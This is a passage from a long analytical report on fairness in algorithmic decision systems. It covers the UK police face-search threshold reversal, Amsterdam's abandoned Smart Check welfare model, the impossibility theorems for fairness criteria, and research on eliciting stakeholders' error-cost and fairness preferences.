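The phrase "a small number of cases" gives the police some support, because it suggests that most officers did not misuse the results in this way. But a safeguard that depends on officers understanding what a match means cannot protect someone whose investigator treats the match as evidence. The inspectors' findings also make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because they include missing records, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. If officers do not log a search, an innocent person may never learn why police came to the door, and nobody can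 later count these cases.

The data regulator, the ICO, had found similar problems a few months earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, forces' compliance with the rules was weaker in retrospective searches than in live facial recognition. The ICO asked for better training, clearer records, senior oversight and checks for accuracy and bias.

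CaraComp also reports the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Before the threshold went up, the figure was 56%. The two percentages may not count exactly the same thing, and a change in the photos police upload could explain some of the rise.

### What was weighed and what stayed unpublished

In 2024 the police chiefs had to weigh the number of leads, and the crimes those leads might solve or prevent, against equal treatment and the interest of innocent people in not becoming suspects. They first gave more weight to reducing the bias, but after the forces complained, they gave more weight to the leads. The forces had a strong voice because they used the system every day and could see what they had lost. People in the database could not complain about false matches they did not know about, and crime victims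 could not know which cases had lost a lead. The Home Office knew of the bias throughout and continued to supply the software.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police were using. But the Home Office did state in its summary that, at the operational setting, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's results, the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, and at 0.85 it is 97.4%. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, police were using a setting at which at least 9.9% of the searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false candidate. In its summary, the Home Office referred only to "a limited set of circumstances" in which the algorithm is more likely to include some groups incorrectly.

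The published figures also leave out facts needed to judge the reversal: how many of the lost leads were correct, how many people police questioned because of a false lead, and how often operators reject false candidates from each group. Police might have a reason to keep the exact threshold secret if criminals could exploit it, although it is hard to see how a suspect caught on CCTV would do so. Even then, the Home Office could publish the error rates for every group at the chosen threshold without revealing the threshold.

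### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm and would test it early in 2026. Wilding and Boffey reported that the department expected it to be in operation that year. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, forces can start using it only "from next year".

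The department's claims about the new algorithm have also become stronger. In 2025 it said police could use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". A year later it called the algorithm "without bias". The earlier statement was narrower, since it was about statistical significance and applied only to certain settings. A force could still choose another setting, and if the fairest one returns too few leads, the 2024 argument could start again.

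In the November announcement, the government also promised a law requiring forces to use facial recognition proportionately and the technology to be rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee its use and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The government would write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the watchdog. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles. The police inspectors also see a need for legislation, because there is no comprehensive statutory framework and forces struggle to understand the legal basis for their searches.

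These powers would address part of what went wrong in 2024. It would be much harder to leave an independent body uninformed for over a year if it could inspect forces and demand their test results. But the chiefs already knew about the bias from independent testing when they reversed their decision. The announcement does not cover who would set thresholds, or whether a force would have to publish the error rates at the threshold it uses.

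In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but lists several gaps. He asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, whether the new body will have enough resources, and who will determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each application. The government has not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Forces will keep using the old algorithm for searches until the new one arrives.

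## Choosing which kind of equality between groups to require

In the laboratory test of police face searches, raising the threshold removed the difference between groups in false positives but created a difference in true matches. Anyone who wants a system to treat groups equally therefore has to choose which quantity should be equal. Amsterdam's officials faced this choice with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation.

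Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. More than half find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on joint reporting by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

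The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, to calculate a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, but they knew that other facts could act as proxies for them.

### Four answers from one model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four figures for the first version of the model, and someone might want any one of them to be equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

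| What should be equal | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Whom it protects | Who looks worse treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Anyone who finds an investigation a burden, deserved or not | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | People the model has flagged | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Anyone about to apply | Non-Dutch |
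| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Applicants who have done nothing wrong | Non-Dutch |

Researchers call equality in the first row statistical parity and equality in the second row, which is one minus precision, predictive parity. The second rate matters to an applicant whom an investigator already suspects, because it determines how much weight a flag deserves. A Dutch applicant could complain that flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

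The third and fourth rows count the same wrongly flagged people but divide that count by different totals. The third row gives the chance of a wrongful flag for someone who is about to apply and may not know whether their paperwork contains an error. The fourth gives the chance for someone whose application is in order. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is much wider in the fourth row.

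The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, which was 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. About 53% of Dutch applicants therefore had nothing to investigate, so the base rate was 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The figures above also imply that the model's recall was 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants.

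Recall matters if an investigation can also help the person investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), a summary of Trouw's account, says the aim was to prevent debt, since people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back. By that reasoning, an applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed is worse off. The model missed 56% of Dutch applicants with something to investigate and 41% of non-Dutch ones, so it served Dutch applicants worse on this criterion.

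### Why the criteria cannot all hold

The best-known dispute over such figures began in 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a US score for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 and that ProPublica counted 5 and above as high risk. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

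Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. For any group and any way of flagging people:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

The formula follows from the definitions. The share of a group that is correctly flagged equals the group's base rate times recall. There are (1 − precision) / precision wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the correctly flagged share by that ratio gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing the result by 1 − base rate, the share of the group with nothing to find, gives the false positive rate.

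| Part of the formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate / (1 − base rate) | 0.888 | 1.482 | 1.67 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.444 | 0.592 | 1.33 |
| Product: false positive rate | 0.259 | 0.439 | 1.70 |

The products necessarily match the published rates, because the base rates and recall come from the same figures, but the table shows where the gap arises. If precision and recall had been equal for the two groups, the middle two ratios would both have been 1, and the false positive rate would still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with equal precision and recall, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.

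Precision, recall and the false positive rate can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no false positives. Critics of ProPublica argued that its cut-off was too low and that high risk would be better defined as a score above 7. Chouldechova found that the gaps between groups persisted at that cut-off. A cut-off that high is also hard to reconcile with published estimates that missing a reoffender is at least 2.6 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk.

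Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups;
- people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

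These requirements conflict when base rates differ between groups, unless prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positives and x the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. With perfect prediction, x is 0 and y is 1, so the left side is undefined and the base rates can differ.

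Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Allowing small departures from the conditions therefore doesn't remove the problem when base rates are as far apart as 47% and 60%. Replacing the model with people doesn't remove it either, because the result also holds for human judgements.

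### What the theorem leaves open

Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Neither proof supports a claim that strong. The proofs rule out full equality on every criterion at once, but not a change that narrows every gap.

Suppose the city had found better information about Dutch applicants, so that the model's precision and recall for them rose to the levels it already reached for non-Dutch applicants.

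| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 11.3 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 6.3 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged share of the group | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Recall | 14.8 | 0 |

Every gap shrinks, but the gap in false positive rates barely does, and better data of this kind could not close it. A team that believes every improvement must make something else worse might not look for such data.

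Trade-offs are much harder to avoid when a team keeps the same model and only moves the thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 changes its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, which makes both kinds of error nearly equal across the groups. But the precision of its flags falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while the first group's stays at about 73%. Staff would also flag only the person from the second group when two people have the same 40% risk, which some people would call unfair in itself.

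### Why Amsterdam chose the burden on the whole group

Amsterdam's officials chose the third row of the first table, so that each group would have the same share of wrongly flagged people. They reasoned that groundless investigations harm people and that this harm should fall evenly across groups. They rejected equal precision because they thought it was mostly about the model's efficiency and neglected the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups. Officials made the choice in Amsterdam, but researchers have also asked lay people to choose between criteria like these.

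*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) contains a decision tree from the Aequitas project that leads to the same criterion. The user first decides whether the system's intervention hurts or helps people. If it hurts them, false positives matter most, and the user then chooses whether to compare the chances of a false positive among everyone in the group, the people flagged, or the people who should have been left alone. A team that regards investigations as punishment therefore compares false positives, while one that regards them as protection from debt compares missed cases. Smart Check's sponsors described it in both ways.

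The handbook mentions a practical advantage of the city's criterion. Testers need to know only how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged and how large the group is. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged people had nothing wrong, which a city that investigates only suspicious cases cannot know reliably. The criterion therefore made it easier to compare the model with caseworkers.

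But meeting it exactly would have left a large inequality between innocent people. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application would still have been almost a third more likely to face a wrongful investigation than a Dutch one. The city could defend this on the grounds that people about to apply would face equal risks in both groups, but that would be harder to explain to someone whose application was faultless.

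The false positive rate is not a safe substitute. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's rate falls if more of its members do not reoffend, even when courts wrongly detain the same number of people. The same objection applies to the city's criterion. The model wrongly flagged about 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If another 300 applied with simple, faultless forms and the model flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would drop from 44% to 25% and its wrongly flagged share from 17.7% to 13.6%. Both figures would then be slightly below those for Dutch applicants, although the same 177 people would still be investigated. Only the share of flags that were wrong would stay the same.

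*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also shows that worse predictions can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate, so a team can make a system's rates equal by making its predictions worse. Both problems are much easier to spot when testers publish the counts for each group as well as the criterion they chose.

Even the formulas need checking. The handbook correctly defines "equalized odds" as equal recall and equal false positive rates, but then gives the formula for precision. A team that copied that formula would be testing for predictive parity, which the city had decided against.

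### Disputed labels

These figures all depend on what counted as "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned the same bias, and part of the difference in base rates would reflect the caseworkers rather than the applicants.

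A modest number of wrong labels could change the comparison. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, and 354 of those flags were correct according to the labels. Suppose 34 of those 354 applicants had done nothing that needed investigating, while all the labels for Dutch applicants were right. The share of flags that were wrong would then be slightly higher for non-Dutch applicants, and they would fare worse in every row of the first table. The COMPAS data have a similar weakness because they record new arrests rather than new crimes.

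Under the decision tree in the city's handbook, teams decide whether they trust the labels before they consider any criteria based on errors. Teams that don't trust them are directed to test whether changing a person's sensitive characteristic would change the decision. The handbook adds that people can generally trust the labels in most datasets, but that was optimistic for a model trained on caseworkers' suspicions.

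### Reweighting for nationality

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

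The analysts also tested the caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' bias ran in the opposite direction to the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing them with the model would have shifted the burden of wrongful flags from these groups to others.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they fixed the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Among applicants without the label, the team would give Western ones less weight and non-Western ones more. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is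 less likely to rely on facts that indicate nationality.

The method worked as intended, and Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the team had adjusted only for nationality, and two other results got worse.

Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and this gap grew substantially after reweighting. The likely reason is that reweighting raised the scores of Western applicants and lowered those of non-Western ones, so the model flagged more borderline Western cases and fewer borderline non-Western ones. Borderline flags are the most likely to be wrong.

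Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting also widened this difference. The theorem does not require this, because it compares criteria for the same pair of groups and does not cover effects on a third group. The difference grew because reweighting changed how much the score depended on facts correlated with being a parent. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, which a spokesperson later confirmed.

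Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials that equal results for people with a migration background overall would not guarantee equal results for women in that group, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer cases to test, which makes such biases harder to detect.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July.

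The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Chance could explain part of this. Suppose the applicants included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A model that treated both alike would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. The reversal for nationality is harder to dismiss, because the team had just corrected the model for nationality. They had shown that the reweighted model treated nationalities about equally on one set of cases, but this result did not hold on the next set.

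The model also failed at its main task. The city wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more applications. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding those that needed a closer look.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of people. If about 7% of new applications really deserved investigation, the standard correction for a changed base rate would turn a score of 0.56 into a risk of about 9%. By using that threshold, the city would be treating one missed case as about as bad as ten groundless investigations, the opposite of what it said it wanted. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the true share and the training cases were unusual in other ways. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but there is no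 reason to expect it would have removed the bias.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

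The register now lists the model as out of use. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also still describes the evaluation of the pilot as upcoming.

### Who could object, and to what

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted academics, including Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, who told the journalists that a model built on past investigations would inherit their biases.

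The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders who represent the people Smart Check would screen. City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After two more meetings, the city agreed to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias, such as age.

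The council was still opposed. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check screened for a wider range of problems than fraud, including paperwork mistakes, so 3% was not its base rate. But the figure supported the council's main point that the city would be screening everyone to find a few dishonest people. Henk Kroon, who advises benefit recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports similar distrust in a later study of benefit recipients.

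No fairness criterion could have resolved these objections. A model that wrongly flags the same share of every group may still flag far too many people, and even a model that flags very few may be an intrusion that people have good reason to refuse. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, because "there was too much emotion in that group". He may be right, but his remark does not address the council's argument about proportionality, which did not depend on emotion.

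Elected councillors had little influence either. The city told them about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She thought questions such as when profiling is justified were political and could not be settled with a checklist.

### Two readings of the same case

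On one reading, the process worked. The city tested the model before using it, compared it with city staff, gave journalists access to it, ran a limited pilot and stopped when the results were bad. In the Dutch government's childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, officials who relied on an algorithm's risk profiles wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Amsterdam put far fewer people at risk and found the problem within months.

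The other reading is that the people being screened could change details of the system but could not refuse its purpose. The timing supports this, since the city continued for 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to stop in March 2022. When Groot Wassink did stop, he cited bias, not the council's objections about rights and proportionality. Those objections would have been just as strong if the pilot had produced equal shares of wrongly flagged people across groups, but the city would probably have carried on.

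Both readings fit the facts because they are about different decisions. The city carefully tested whether the model met its criteria, but it was much less open about whether to build such a model at all, and better testing could not have made up for that. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the wider disagreement as being about whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. Someone who believes that screening welfare applicants is one of those uses has no reason to care which rate is equal between groups.

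Giving the Participation Council a veto would have had drawbacks too. Its members do not represent taxpayers, or applicants who might have avoided debt. Stopping Smart Check also left the caseworkers in charge, and the city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision" for that reason. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminates and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

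De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied, instead. The Participation Council might well have welcomed this. The city would still have had to choose a fairness criterion. But the main harm would have been overlooking someone in need, so the city would have compared groups on recall instead of on wrongful flags.

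## Finding out what trade-offs stakeholders want

Amsterdam's officials chose Smart Check's fairness criterion themselves. To let welfare applicants choose, they would have needed a question that applicants could answer. The most direct question is how many groundless investigations are as bad as one missed mistake (the error-cost ratio k), but few people have ever had to put a number on something like this.

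In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to compare two kinds of error in rating cancer risk. All ten said it was worse to rate someone with cancer as low risk than to rate a healthy person as high risk, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare the results of two systems and say which they preferred.

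Such a preference puts a bound on k. In the screening programme, someone who prefers setting A must put k above 5.07, and someone who prefers B must put it below. Choosing between another pair of settings with a different break-even point narrows the range further, without the person ever having to name a number.

### Halving the range

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turned this idea into a procedure called metric elicitation. Researchers need a model that estimates each person's risk, so that they can work out the results at any threshold. They also assume that the person judges results by a linear metric:

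value = a × true negatives + (1 − a) × true positives

The aim is to find the weight a, which is the same quantity as the cost c of a false positive, so k = (1 − a)/a. The best threshold is therefore a, and the results get steadily worse as the threshold moves away from it in either direction. This gives the value a single peak, which researchers can find as follows:

1. Start with the whole range of thresholds, from 0 to 1.
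2. Divide the range into four equal parts. This gives five thresholds, counting both ends. Work out the confusion matrix for each.
3. Show the person the matrices for neighbouring thresholds, two at a time, and ask which they prefer.
4. Keep the half of the range that contains the peak, judging by these answers.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint as a.

According to Hiranandani's *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), three questions per round are enough. The table shows one possible search that ends at 0.141, the result for three of Ali and colleagues' ten participants.

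| Round | Thresholds still possible | Values of k still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | Any |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 or more |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | 3 or more |
| 3 | 0.063 to 0.188 | 4.3 to 15 |
| 4 | 0.094 to 0.156 | 5.4 to 9.7 |
| 5 | 0.125 to 0.156 | 5.4 to 7 |

Each extra round halves the remaining range, and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Their proof allows for wrong answers only when the person finds the two results almost equally good. More questions will reduce the part of the error in the final weight that comes from the width of the last range, but not the part that depends on how small a difference the person can judge. The researchers tested the method on simulated answers that followed a known metric, so the tests could not show whether people answer this way.

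People who misread the display can also answer easy pairs incorrectly. A mistake in the first round distorts the result most, because the procedure permanently discards half the range. If the right value was in that half, later answers will tend to push the result towards the edge of the remaining range. A result close to an early cut is therefore a reason to repeat the first questions.

The linear metric is also a strong assumption, because it counts the thousandth false alarm as exactly as bad as the first. That is wrong for a clinic with 500 follow-up appointments, where every alarm after the 500th lengthens the queue. Hiranandani's thesis extends the method to ratios such as the F1 score, to quadratic formulas and to metrics that penalise differences between groups. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends it to trade-offs beyond accuracy and fairness. These formulas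 have more unknown weights, so people generally have to answer more questions.

### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali and colleagues ran the first practical test. They trained a model on half of a set of 699 breast tumour records and used the other half to calculate results at different thresholds. Participants joined by video call and chose between pairs of results per 100 patients, drawn as flow charts and bar charts. After the search found each person's weight, the researchers asked for 15 more choices without mentioning the new stage. They then checked how many of these choices the weight predicted.

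| Weight on true negatives | Implied k | Participants | Share of the 15 choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

For two participants, one missed cancer was as bad as about 31 false alarms, and for a third it was as bad as fewer than two. For nine of the ten participants, the weight predicted at least 87% of their further choices.

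Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline to compare these percentages with, but a rough one can be calculated geometrically. Hiranandani drew the 15 pairs at random from a small circle of possible results, so the differences within pairs pointed in all directions about equally often. For such pairs, always choosing the system that misses fewer cancers gives the same answer as a k of 6 or 7 about 95% of the time. Even choosing the more accurate system gives the same answer as a k of 7 about 80% of the time. The test therefore confirms that participants cared more about missed cancers, but it barely distinguishes a k of 7 from a k of 31. Pairs for which these two values give different answers would make a much better test.

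The search also stopped early, once the range was no wider than 0.05, which takes five rounds. For the two participants at 0.031, the final range was 0.016 to 0.047, which corresponds to a k between 20 and 63. The thresholds in the medical debate about when to offer tamoxifen, from 1.66% to 3%, all fall inside that range. For the participant at 0.359, the final range of k was only 1.7 to 1.9. A fixed tolerance therefore gives the least precise k for the people who care most about missed cases.

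The participants were all between 25 and 28 and had, or were studying for, graduate degrees. None reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. The researchers hadn't described what each error would mean for a patient, and participants later said they would have liked to know the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, and the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Without this information, they may have made different assumptions about the disease and its treatment, so some of the spread from 1.8 to 31 could reflect disagreement about facts rather than values.

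*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), a later study of a different problem, did include a baseline. It concerned recommendations on what people could change to get a different decision from a system. Over two days, participants chose between pairs of recommendations, and the researchers learned a set of weights for each person. These weights correctly predicted people's preferences 84% of the time, clearly better than standard measures such as the size of the required change. This supports learning weights from pairwise choices, but not the halving procedure or its use for errors.

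### Five groups in a job-matching study

The job-matching study by Yokota and Nakao also used pairwise choices, but with far more people (837). Participants chose between two invented models after seeing tables of ten job applicants. The tables showed each applicant's race (Black or white), expertise (high or low), whether an employer had hired them, and what each model had predicted. The models' predictions differed for only two applicants, whom the researchers picked at random. From each person's 20 choices, the researchers estimated how much weight that person gave to seven metrics, three of which concerned fairness. They then sorted people with similar weights into five groups.

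| Group | People | Gave priority to | Gave low priority to | More common than in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision | Nothing notable |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity | Nothing notable |
| C | 41 | Equal recall for Black and white applicants; selecting experts | Equal shares selected | Over five years of programming (56% against 35%) |
| D | 29 | Nothing clear | Equal recall; selecting experts | High income (41% against 33%); non-white (21% against 11%) |
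| E | 22 | Equal shares selected; specificity | Equal recall | High income (64% against 33%); aged 45 or over (27% against 14%) |

Only the 92 people in the three small groups had clear views on the fairness metrics. Group E contained more employees than employers, and more people with little higher education. Gender and political party were not strongly associated with any group. These are only associations, and some involve very few people. For example, Group D had six non-white members where about three would be expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

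The split between A and B, which together made up 89% of the sample, may not reflect a real difference in priorities. The scores ran from −1 to 1, and a low priority appears to mean a score below zero. Taken literally, the scores mean that members of group A preferred models whose predictions of success were more often wrong, other things being equal. More likely, 20 choices were too few to separate precision from specificity, since both rise when a model makes fewer false positives. Random clicking could also produce two groups of similar size with opposite patterns and no link to any personal attribute, though the researchers did remove 189 of the original 1,100 respondents for failing attention checks. A further safeguard would be to estimate each person's weights from 15 choices and test whether those weights predict the other five.

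### When people choose or write the criteria

In both studies, the researchers chose in advance which metrics participants could consider. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let participants make more of the evaluation decisions. They recruited 30 people with no AI training as possible loan applicants and spent nearly two hours with each. The participants explored a model that used 20 facts about a person to rate their credit as good or bad. They picked the facts on which the model should treat people equally, chose a fairness criterion for each from a menu or described their own, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept.

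Experts working with this dataset usually check age, gender and sometimes whether the person is a foreign worker. The 26 participants in the main analysis chose an average of six facts to check. Fifteen of them included whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and some explained that it had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Twenty of the 26 used different criteria for different facts.

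Altogether, participants made 128 pairings of a fact with a criterion. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairings. It requires that a person's rating stay the same if only that fact about them changes. For 28 pairings, participants wrote their own criterion, mostly by combining existing ones. Nobody chose statistical parity (here, equal shares of good ratings), although experts use it often.

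Participants set strict tolerances, averaging between about 3% and 6% for the most common pairings, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. But participants did not have to accept anything in return, such as more unpaid loans, so the figures show what they would like rather than what they would trade for it. Very low tolerances can also be impossible to check. The test data contained 200 applicants. If a model treated two groups of 100 exactly alike and gave good ratings to about 70% of each, chance alone would produce a gap of more than three percentage points over half the time.

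The main analysis excludes four of the 30 participants because they judged fairness by which facts the model used, whereas the study was about the model's results. A second study suggests that their view is common. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them, then helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could test. The participants produced 47 criteria, and 12 of the 18 wrote at least one about how the model reaches its decisions.

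| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One standard metric | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers get a good rating as often as others |
| Several standard metrics combined | 8 | Changing someone's gender never changes their rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new rule about results | 6 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers get a good rating by mistake as often as others |
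| A rule about the facts used | 18 | Credit history counts for more than any other fact, and gender and age count for nothing |

No value of k can express the last kind, because two models can have identical confusion matrices even if only one uses gender. Standard fairness metrics could not express several other requests either. One participant wanted to protect people under 25 and over 65 together, although experts using this dataset normally protect only the young. Two wanted the tolerance to vary with circumstances. Three wanted to limit the ordinary false negative rate, which is the share of creditworthy people whom the model turned down, without comparing groups. The researchers had not shown them this metric.

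A rule about which facts a model may use might not achieve what the person who proposed it wants. Amsterdam left nationality out of Smart Check, but the first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. When a stakeholder proposes a rule such as "never use gender", evaluators should therefore show them how men and women fare under it and ask whether those results are good enough.

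These participants had a lot of help. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes, and when the software could not handle an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot. Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a test of the concepts, so people without technical training can do this work when someone explains it well. The test can't show whether each formula captured what the participant meant, but participants reviewed and confirmed the criteria that researchers had structured for them.

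### What each method can reveal

| Method | What evaluators can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two sets of totals | How someone trades missed cases against false alarms | Views on which facts the model may use; objections to both options |
| Choosing from a menu of criteria | Which idea of fairness someone prefers, and for whom | Ideas that are not on the menu; what the person would give up |
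| Judging single cases | Which details of a person's situation matter | Views on how common each error should be |
| Workshops and open interviews | New criteria, reasons, and objections to the system itself | Exact weights; the views of people who stay quiet |

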